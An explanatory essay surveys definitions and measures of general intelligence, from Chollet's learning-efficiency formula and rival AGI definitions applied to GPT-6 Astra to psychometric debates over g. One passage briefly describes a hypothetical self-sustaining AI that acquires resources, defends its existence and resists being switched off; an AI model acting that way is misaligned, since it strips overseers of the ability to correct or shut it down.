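The theorems rule out a system that is better than others at every conceivable problem, because a learner has to assume something about the world, and any assumption will be wrong in some possible worlds. But a rogue AI would have to deal only with the actual world, where our own assumptions work.

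### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that it is a mistake to measure intelligence by performance at all, because engineers can give a program skill at almost any task without making it intelligent. They can write the solution into the program themselves or supply practically unlimited training data.

His example of the second method is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat some of the best human players. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, while a human professional learns the whole game in a small fraction of a lifetime. Within days of its makers opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

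Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it then had. In a simplified form, the contribution of each task T is:

value of T × skill reached × (generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))

The system's intelligence is the average of this quantity over a chosen scope of tasks, after allowing for the different courses of training it might receive. Priors are the share of the solution already in the system before training. Experience is the amount of new, relevant information the system received during training, relative to the length of the solution. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that one could not get from the starting system together with the simplest program that handled the training examples perfectly. If the final test only repeats the training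 examples, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 1.1. The first gets 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5 and the second gets 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. Chollet would count the first as three times as intelligent on this task, although the two are equally skilled.

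He rejects Legg and Hutter's hope of a single scale for every mind. He thinks human intelligence is quite specialised, as human bodies are. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not function on the surface of Venus. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well and three-dimensional ones less well, and are effectively helpless with four-dimensional ones.

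So Chollet calls a human frame of reference "necessary". He proposes to test machines on tasks that matter to people, and to assume only the knowledge that people probably have at birth. For a list of that knowledge he turns to a theory from developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which has four parts:

- Objects hold together, persist over time and affect each other by contact.
- Some objects are agents that pursue goals.
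- Small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

The case for calling this frame necessary is weaker than it sounds, because Chollet's reason for choosing human tasks is practical. He shows that a measure of intelligence needs some scope of tasks, and human tasks are the only ones he thinks we can meaningfully assess at present. Nothing in his formula is specific to people, so someone could apply it to tasks that matter to dolphins instead. He also accepts that a machine could learn more efficiently than we do or over a broader scope, so even a measure with human priors built in can describe a machine that surpasses us.

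Chollet turned the idea into a set of visual puzzles called ARC. The solver sees a few examples of a rule applied to coloured grids and must apply the rule to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a test may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. The percentage of puzzles solved also doesn't measure efficiency, which is central to Chollet's definition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, though it measured efficiency by cost, which is only a rough stand-in for Chollet's priors and experience.

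However, the bare score may be the right measure for judging danger, because a machine that needed a huge number of examples to learn to break into computers can still do it.

### Three machines and three tests

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that the Legg–Hutter and Chollet measures wrongly treat intelligence as a property of software, when success also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the world that determines what counts as success. He prefers an unweighted comparison, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more.

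In a made-up example, three machines take tests in mathematics, vision and physical tasks, with each test marked out of 100.

| | Mathematics | Vision | Physical tasks | Average, weighted 80/10/10 | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 10 | 81 | 48.3 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 90 | 66 | 80 |
| C | 97 | 95 | 92 | 96.3 | 94.7 |

Whether A is more intelligent than B depends on how the tests are weighted. If mathematics gets 80 per cent of the weight, A wins by 81 to 66. With equal weights, B wins by 80 to about 48. If the other two tests share the remaining weight equally, A leads only when mathematics gets more than 65 per cent. Nothing about the machines determines whether the weight should be above or below that threshold. A company that wants theorems can reasonably set it above, and a company that wants warehouse robots can reasonably set it below.

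C is better than both A and B at these three things, whatever the weights are, because it beats them on every test. It leads B by 37 points in mathematics, 5 in vision and 2 in physical tasks, so its weighted average must be at least 2 points higher than B's.

C's lead doesn't depend on how the tests are marked, as long as better work gets a higher mark. If an examiner marked physical tasks out of 1,000, or gave extra credit for the hardest mathematics questions, the averages would change and so might the order of A and B, but C would still come first in each subject.

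Bennett's version is slightly less robust because its ranking depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark is 80, A passes only mathematics and B passes only the other two, so neither is more adaptable. If it is 50, B passes everything and is more adaptable than A. C passes everything in both cases.

However, whether C beats B on every test depends on which tests we include. If we add a fourth test, finding truffles by smell, and B scores 70 to C's 20, C no longer beats B at everything. If we split vision into smaller parts, we might also find that B is better at recognising faces in dim light.

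Leike and Hutter proved that if the list of tasks includes every computable environment, no agent can do at least as well as another on all of them and better on some. They did this by finding a point where the two agents would act differently, then constructing an environment that rewards the weaker agent's action and punishes the stronger agent's. An agent can therefore be "better at everything" only on a restricted list, which in practice means everything that matters for some purpose.

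### Is generality always relative?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) generalizes the dependence on weights. Majumdar argues that a system can be an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A claim to have built an AGI that doesn't specify these is, Majumdar holds, undefined rather than false.

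Part of the thesis is clearly right. No machine can solve every problem, because Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So "general" has to mean general over some range of problems. But Majumdar's theorems don't support the whole thesis.

According to the first theorem, a system can count as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. The proof puts all the probability on a single task. Machine A would pass if every task were mathematics and fail if every task were physical. The theorem is true, but its proof uses an extreme case, much as reducing an exam to one question could change almost anybody's result.

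In summarising the second theorem, which is about fragility, Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system lose its status as an AGI. But the theorem itself covers only changes larger than the share of tasks that the definition lets a system fail. If that share is 5 per cent, a system that never fails under the original distribution will keep its status until more than 5 per cent of the probability has moved to tasks that it can't do. A tiny change can disqualify a system that already fails 4.99 per cent of the time, but the same is true of borderline cases under any pass mark.

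Another theorem supports the other side. Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average across all distributions equals its score on its worst task. That score is 10 for A, 60 for B and 92 for C. If the pass mark is 90, C passes under every distribution, so nobody has to specify one.

Majumdar grants that standards based on the worst case are well defined, but sets them aside because adding a single impossible task to the list would ruin anyone's score. That is a good reason to choose the list carefully. It leaves the more modest thesis that generality is relative to a set of tasks. Whether generality also depends on how often each task occurs depends on how unevenly the system performs across them.

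*The Relativity of AGI* also argues that no program can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that applies to practically any question about what programs do, including whether a program will ever print the word "hello". People still test software despite this limit, and an examiner can run a system on every task if the list is finite and there is a time limit.

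Majumdar's definition also, oddly, requires an AGI to keep to its constraints nearly all the time, and those constraints can include safety rules. A machine that outdid people at every task on the list but ignored its safety rules half the time would not count as an AGI. Anyone who used this definition to decide whether rogue AI is possible would therefore, from the start, exclude much of what people fear.

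### What "smarter than humans" can mean

Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Kelly asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence that such an order exists. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond human ability, but it is poor at much else.

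Kelly is right about cases like these. Most pairs of animals are probably like A and B, and the question of which is smarter has no answer until someone chooses the weights. The same is true of a person and any machine that is better at some things that matter and worse at others.

But Kelly also predicts in the same essay that "no one entity will do all we do better". This is a claim about the relation between C and B, and he evidently expects readers to understand it. He compares it to the history of physical machines, which as a class beat us at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. If we can understand what it would mean for one machine to do that, we can understand at least one thing that "smarter than humans" could mean. Kelly may be right that no such machine will exist, but this is a prediction about what engineers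 will manage to build, and evidence can count for or against it.

Claims about amounts of intelligence are harder to justify because intelligence has many dimensions. Saying that a machine is ten times as intelligent as a person, or that machine intelligence is growing exponentially, requires a scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of an intelligence explosion needs a quantity on its vertical axis. A forecaster can use scores on a named test, but should then explain why that test matters. The claim that machines will overtake people at every task on a stated list doesn't require such a scale.

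People would still write the list of tasks, so a human yardstick of a kind remains. We include planning, science and persuasion, and leave out tasks involving acorns, because of what we care about. But the list specifies only which jobs a machine must do, not how it must do them or what it must be like. In the same way, dockers and their employers decided what counted as unloading a ship, but a crane that does it better doesn't have to resemble a docker.

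## Disputed definitions of AGI and whether the target is vague or incoherent

Definitions of AGI differ over which tasks count and how many of them a machine must be able to do. Some draw their tasks from the economy, others from psychology, and at least one has no fixed list.

### Four working definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The economy determines which tasks count and what they are worth, but the definition leaves open how to measure "most". Suppose desk work accounts for 60 per cent of a country's wages and 40 per cent of its working hours. A system that outperformed people at all desk work and no physical work would meet the definition if "most" were measured by wages but not by hours.

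Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) propose "levels of AGI" in *Position*, rather than a single threshold. They rate a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. An Emerging system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A Competent one matches at least the median skilled adult, an Expert reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso reaches the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A Competent AGI has to meet the Competent standard on most cognitive tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that under this scheme AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso, while the chatbots of 2024 are only Emerging AGI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they also object that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and they propose five grades of generality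 instead.

Whether a machine qualifies as AGI depends heavily on which adults it has to beat. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a newer DeepMind scheme that covers ten abilities, including learning, attention and social cognition, and compares machines with a demographically representative sample of adults. Comparing them with skilled adults would set a very different standard. For example, a mediocre student of Finnish would rank near the top of a representative sample of Brazilians at translating the language, because hardly anyone in the sample could do it, but near the bottom of a group of professional Finnish translators.

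In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient across mental tasks as a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities to test from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on test scores. Ten broad abilities count for ten points each, and each divides into narrower ones that graders check with particular tasks. In one task, the system must recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. In another, it sorts cards by an unstated rule, which it must work out from being told whether each choice was right.

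| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so its total can't be lower under any choice of weights. But the size of that total depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score about 44 if long-term memory storage were worth 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, and about 63 if storage were left out. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and they recommend reporting the whole profile because the total can hide a crippling gap. They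 also explain that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so many real graduates would presumably fall short of AGI.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* commentary by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), starts from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They decline to set an exact threshold, since any would be arbitrary, and ask whether a machine has given the kind of evidence of intelligence we would accept from a person. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers of such evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert feats such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which very few humans make. Chen and colleagues hold that the best large language models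 (LLMs) had already reached the expert tier. They argue that it would be unfair to demand perfection, a revolutionary discovery or the skills of every profession from a machine, since nobody demands them from an individual human. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do, too".

### One model, four verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, although OpenAI has had a definition in its charter for eight years.

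The society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. One of the most impressive results was on ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles in which the system has to discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96 per cent of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. OpenAI also reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software.

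The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The society found no generally accepted test that would, and some of the proposals it lists are of little use for judging a language model. The coffee test, for example, requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The two ARC scores also differ by 37 points for the same model because of a change of harness, so anyone judging whether it is AGI has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its harness.

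Still, the published results are enough to show roughly where the four definitions part.

| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No if physical work counts, otherwise unsettled | Which work counts, and how much of it employers could hand over |
| Morris and colleagues | At least Emerging, and arguably Competent | Which tasks, and which adults |
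| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably not | Whether saved notes count as memory |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Whether good performance is enough evidence |

The charter is hard to apply because a benchmark that measures success at set tasks doesn't show whether a system meets the charter's standard of outperforming people who do the work for a living. OSWorld 2.0, for example, doesn't show how well a good office administrator would have done on the tasks Astra was given. The charter also requires a high degree of autonomy, but Chen and colleagues concede that language models typically act only when a user gives them a task.

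On the psychometric battery, a model that scores zero for long-term memory storage can't score above 90. But a harness can save a conversation to a file and give the model the relevant lines the next day, so that it can repeat an address the user mentioned. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide the lack of an ability that humans have. Someone who requires only human-level performance would still pass the system, while someone who also requires something like a human mechanism would fail it. The informal definition of AGI, based on a well-educated adult's "versatility and proficiency", doesn't settle who is right.

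Other definitions are so easy to meet that meeting them means little. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declared in 2026 that Astra met the definition Forrester had published thirteen months earlier. Under that definition, a system only needs to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which doesn't fit the usual meaning of "general".

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports a similar exercise, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance supported the claim, but psychometric definitions and those based on learning efficiency did not. The economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that machines were replacing workers. The paper concludes that the leading definitions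 measure different quantities rather than offering rival estimates of the same one.

### What the disputants disagree about

One way to test whether a dispute is only about a word is to ask whether the two sides would still have anything to argue about if they agreed on everything the machine does and will do.

By this test, much of the argument over Astra is about what words mean. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed three people who have thought about the subject for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things they hadn't been trained to do. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, uses Astra and finds that it lacks a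 creative spark and does only what he could do himself, though faster. They could all be right about what these models can do, because Agüera y Arcas is judging breadth, Bach efficiency and Goertzel originality.

Other disagreements remain even when neither side uses the term AGI. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to Chen and colleagues that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of general intelligence, because developers train their systems on similar material. They expect models to falter in real settings that differ only modestly from the benchmarks, and to depend on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes. A sceptic and an enthusiast could test such predictions by each forecasting how many errors a model would make in three months of running a small firm's accounts, and the result would favour one of them.

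One of their predictions looks weaker than it did. They discounted AI proofs of open mathematical problems, partly because a problem can stay open through obscurity and partly because the proofs mostly recombined known techniques. The Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, is too famous to have stayed open through obscurity. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that these equations can break down, producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with what several have done, but that warning limits what can be claimed for Astra and doesn't support the general claim about machines.

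Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the term, which they say originally required flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about Chen and colleagues' commentary, criticises it for treating "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same. In the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story makes the related objection that the commentary defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but dismisses the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Story is right that this needs an explanation. If moving about and handling objects count as human cognitive tasks, language models do badly at them, and otherwise the definition should exclude them from the start.

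In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an objection that would remain even if everyone agreed about behaviour. He uses a giant look-up table, like Block's, to show that a system could give good answers without being intelligent. We normally recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but if we learned that many people had spent years making imitation fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin argues that, likewise, a conversation that is good evidence of intelligence in a person is weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce such conversations.

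This dispute concerns what goes on inside the machine, which matters to anyone who wants to predict its behavior. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin, while the models tended to stay confident. A difference in mechanism could therefore matter a great deal to someone relying on the answers, even if it didn't show in them.

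### Is the target incoherent?

Mueller goes further than these critics and says "general" has no coherent meaning when applied to machine intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) quotes Mueller's description of AGI as "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". The psychologist Steven Pinker also calls general intelligence meaningless, though he exempts g, the statistical factor. He compares g to horsepower, a real quantity that doesn't explain how a car moves. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison to explain what an overall level of intelligence is, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to.

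The idea of AGI has meaning, because people can apply it correctly or incorrectly. A pocket calculator is not an AGI on any of the four definitions, and a machine that outdid the best people at every mental and physical task would be an AGI on all of them. None of the definitions requires an AGI to solve every possible problem, a requirement that would make the idea contradictory because no machine could meet it.

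In December 2025 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that we think of ourselves as general only because we can't imagine most of the problems we can't solve. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that a brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, its architecture could in principle learn anything that a computer can compute.

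LeCun answered that they were mostly disagreeing about vocabulary, and supported his side with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, a visual task is a rule that assigns yes or no to every pattern of a million signals, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules. Describing all the connections in a brain might take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there could be at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. The fraction of possible visual tasks that any brain could perform is therefore close to zero.

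The arithmetic is right, but nearly all of those rules assign yes and no without any pattern, and no creature has ever needed one of them. They resemble the weather records in the no-free-lunch example, which are possible but contain nothing to learn. So the calculation shows that people are not universal, which Hassabis had already conceded. If Anyone Builds It similarly argues that people can't learn to play chess as well as the best machines, but their ability to learn new things is still immensely more general than Deep Blue's.

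Hassabis's argument also has a weakness, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited extra memory could compute anything computable, and nobody would call it a general intelligence. People differ from such a computer because they can learn a very wide range of the things the world requires, within a lifetime and from the evidence available to them. If "general" means universal, LeCun is objecting that the term is empty. If it means something like "as broad as human ability", he is objecting only that the name is misleading, and the definitions above would still work under another name.

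Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have the better-supported complaint, which is mostly about ambiguity. They find at least eight notions of generality in machine learning research. One is the ability to perform many tasks, and another is the capacity to be trained for any of them. A program that can learn chess, Go or draughts but needs separate training for each is general only in the second sense. Other notions concern the variety of a system's data or goals, or whether it can handle material absent from its training. People who use the same word for these different notions can believe they share a goal when they don't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that some definitions hide value judgements. A definition based on economic value, for example, looks purely technical but builds in a judgement about which abilities matter.

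Both charges are fair against much of what people say about AGI, including Huang's announcement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues exempt Morris and colleagues from the first charge because the Morris paper openly examines the disagreement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of one called AGI, which would be reasonable advice even if the term were clear. They also compare AGI with privacy and fairness, which people dispute for good reasons, and say that such disputes are not in themselves a defect. People have argued for decades about what privacy is, but a hospital that publishes its patients' records still violates it.

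The remaining complaint is vagueness. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a region that is clear from afar and vague on arrival. A driver leaving Paris can be sure that the Alps are ahead and still find no point on the road where they begin. This would explain why informed people's dates for the arrival of AGI differ by years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted such disagreement in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, saying that people would probably not agree on the month or even the year.

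A mountain road climbs more or less steadily, but machines have passed people in some abilities long before others. Two observers can disagree about Astra because they draw the border in slightly different places, or because one cares about mathematics and the other about memory. More precise measurement won't settle a disagreement about which abilities matter.

### Where a sharp line matters

Vagueness does harm when money or legal duties depend on exactly when AGI arrives. For years, under an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the companies' attempts to make this workable. In 2019, they announced only that Microsoft would license some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". By December 2024, journalists had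 learned of a later agreement that defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI.

The profit test was precise, but it measured profit rather than general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent. Conversely, a laboratory that gave its AGI away would never reach the threshold. The panel avoided that problem, but its members would have had to choose among conflicting definitions of AGI.

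On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that seem to have ended the difficulty by relying on dates instead of the disputed term "AGI". Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal.

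Legislators can do much the same. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) imposes duties on developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold is arbitrary, like a speed limit, but a company can check whether a model exceeds it. However, the law may miss a dangerous model trained with fewer operations.

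People who worry about rogue AI can also name the abilities that concern them. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI separately from AGI, and say that some could arrive before or after it. One could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids and financial systems. Another could do all of AI research without human help. A third, self-sustaining AI, could operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence. Such a system would be hard to switch off even if it scored poorly on parts of their AGI test, such as auditory processing.

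## Is general intelligence one thing in people and animals?

People are the usual example of general intelligence, so the ingredient argument depends partly on what human intelligence consists of. If people have one general ability in addition to their particular skills, engineers might be able to build something like it and add it to a machine. It is harder to see what engineers would add if people have only many abilities that work together.

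### What g measures

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at rotating shapes in their heads. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed such correlations in 1904, and hundreds of studies have since found that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call this pattern perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

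Spearman analysed such correlations using factor analysis, which approximates a large table of correlations with a few numbers. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with an unobserved factor, and the product of any two loadings should roughly equal the correlation between those two tests. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, shape rotation 0.6 and number series 0.9, then vocabulary should correlate with rotation at 0.48 and with number series at 0.72. Ten tests have 45 correlations among them, so if a single factor fits them all, ten loadings summarise 45 correlations.

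One factor doesn't fit the test scores perfectly. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with shape rotation. Psychologists therefore add narrower factors for groups of similar tests and put the general factor, g, above them. In a varied set of tests, g usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ.

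Kovacs and Conway point out that a general factor, g, is mathematically guaranteed whenever all the correlations in a table are positive. Finding g therefore adds nothing to finding that the scores all correlate positively, and psychologists still have to explain why they do.

Such a factor may cause the correlations or only summarise them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with thermometers and economic indexes. If you take several thermometers to many places, their readings will correlate, and factor analysis will find a single factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but it causes none of them.

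If g is like temperature, people have something that raises or lowers their performance on every test. If it is like an economic index, it only summarises how well they did. Even then it could be useful, because it predicts success in school and at work.

Kovacs and Conway add that g describes differences between people, however it is interpreted. The last survivor of a meteor impact could still reason and remember but would have no g, because there would be nobody to differ from. By the same logic, a species whose members were all equally brilliant would have no g. General intelligence in the sense of broad competence therefore differs from g, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

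### One ability or a hundred

Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on a single general ability, plus something specific to that test. Two later supporters suggested what the common cause might be: Arthur Jensen proposed the speed of mental operations, and Hans Eysenck proposed how efficiently nerves transmit signals. Neither suggestion is generally accepted.

In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without any general ability. Suppose that a mind has 100 small, statistically independent abilities. Each test draws on 50 of them at random, and your score is the sum of your levels in those 50. If the abilities vary equally from person to person, the correlation between two tests is the number of abilities they share, divided by 50. Two random selections of 50 out of 100 share 25 on average, so two tests will correlate at about 0.5. Some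 pairs will overlap more than others by chance, but most correlations will fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

Now give people ten such tests. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. When ten tests all correlate at 0.5, this first component carries

(1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 55 per cent

of the variance, and each of the other nine components carries only 5 per cent. Factor analysis, which leaves out the part of each score that is unique to one test, gives a general factor that accounts for 50 per cent. This is about as large as the g that psychologists find in real people, and the imaginary people have no general ability at all.

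A mind of the kind Spearman described would produce the same table. If a single general ability accounted for half the variance in every test and something specific to each test accounted for the rest, any two tests would again correlate at 0.5. Mathematicians have shown that no statistical analysis of the scores can distinguish the two explanations. A general factor therefore doesn't establish whether people have a separable general ability.

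Defenders of g can reply, with good reason, that it would still measure something real about a person, namely how good their small abilities are on the whole. In the example above, a person's total on the ten tests would correlate at about 0.95 with the sum of all 100 abilities. Deary, Cox and Ritchie, in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, recall the psychologist Cyril Burt's argument that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel, whether we call it corn or describe it as innumerable grains. Thomson himself seems to have been less hostile to g than his reputation suggests. In a 1947 obituary of Spearman, he concluded, "Probably there is a general factor of intelligence."

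But Burt's reply is more useful for ranking people than for building a mind. A measure of general intelligence can be useful even if general intelligence is nothing apart from the separate abilities that make it up. An engineer who wanted to give a machine Thomson's kind of general intelligence would have to supply the hundred abilities.

### Shared bottlenecks

Thomson never identified the small abilities his theory relies on. Kovacs and Conway try to do so in process overlap theory. They hold that each test item requires some processes specific to its subject, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and suppress distractions. Many kinds of test require executive processes, while only spatial tests require spatial ones, so executive processes contribute most to the correlations between scores. But no single process is necessary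 for every item, so under this theory there is no general ability.

Under the theory, a person has to meet each kind of demand separately to get an item right (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*). A strong spatial process can make up for a weak one, but not for a failure of attention. If someone has a 90 per cent chance of meeting an item's spatial demands and a 50 per cent chance of meeting its executive demands, the chance of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. Perfect spatial ability would raise it only to 50 per cent, while perfect executive processes would raise it to 90 per cent. Poor executive processes therefore hold a person back on many unrelated tests.

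Deary and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because tests of working memory and executive function correlate so closely with reasoning tests that they may just be measuring g. They would prefer an explanation that starts from the brain. People differ in the overall health of their white matter, the wiring that connects brain regions, and these differences account for about 10 per cent of the variance in g. Adding other measures of brain health raises the figure to about 20 per cent, at least in older people. They suggest that many partly unrelated biological influences might together produce g, which might then act as a single cause of test performance. g would then be real, but it would be a property of the brain's general condition, which helps with whatever the brain does.

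### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose a mutualism model, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a large vocabulary helps a child understand more explanations and so learn to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out the meanings of more new words. The model explains the correlations without requiring a common cause or overlapping tests.

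The model borrows its equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from each other's presence:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its rate of growth, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability i gets from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Growth stops when

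xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each ability ends up at its unaided level plus the help it receives.

Two hypothetical children, Ben and Ann, would each reach 10 in vocabulary if their reasoning didn't help it. Without help from vocabulary, Ben's reasoning would also reach 10, but Ann's would reach 16. If M is 0.5 in both directions, Ben finishes with 20 in each ability. Ann finishes with 28 in reasoning and 24 in vocabulary, and her vocabulary is better than Ben's only because she reasons better. Across a large group of children whose unaided levels in the two abilities were unrelated and equally variable, the final levels would correlate at 0.8. Real abilities probably help each other much less than this, but van der Maas and colleagues report that even sparse and weak links are enough to make all the correlations positive.

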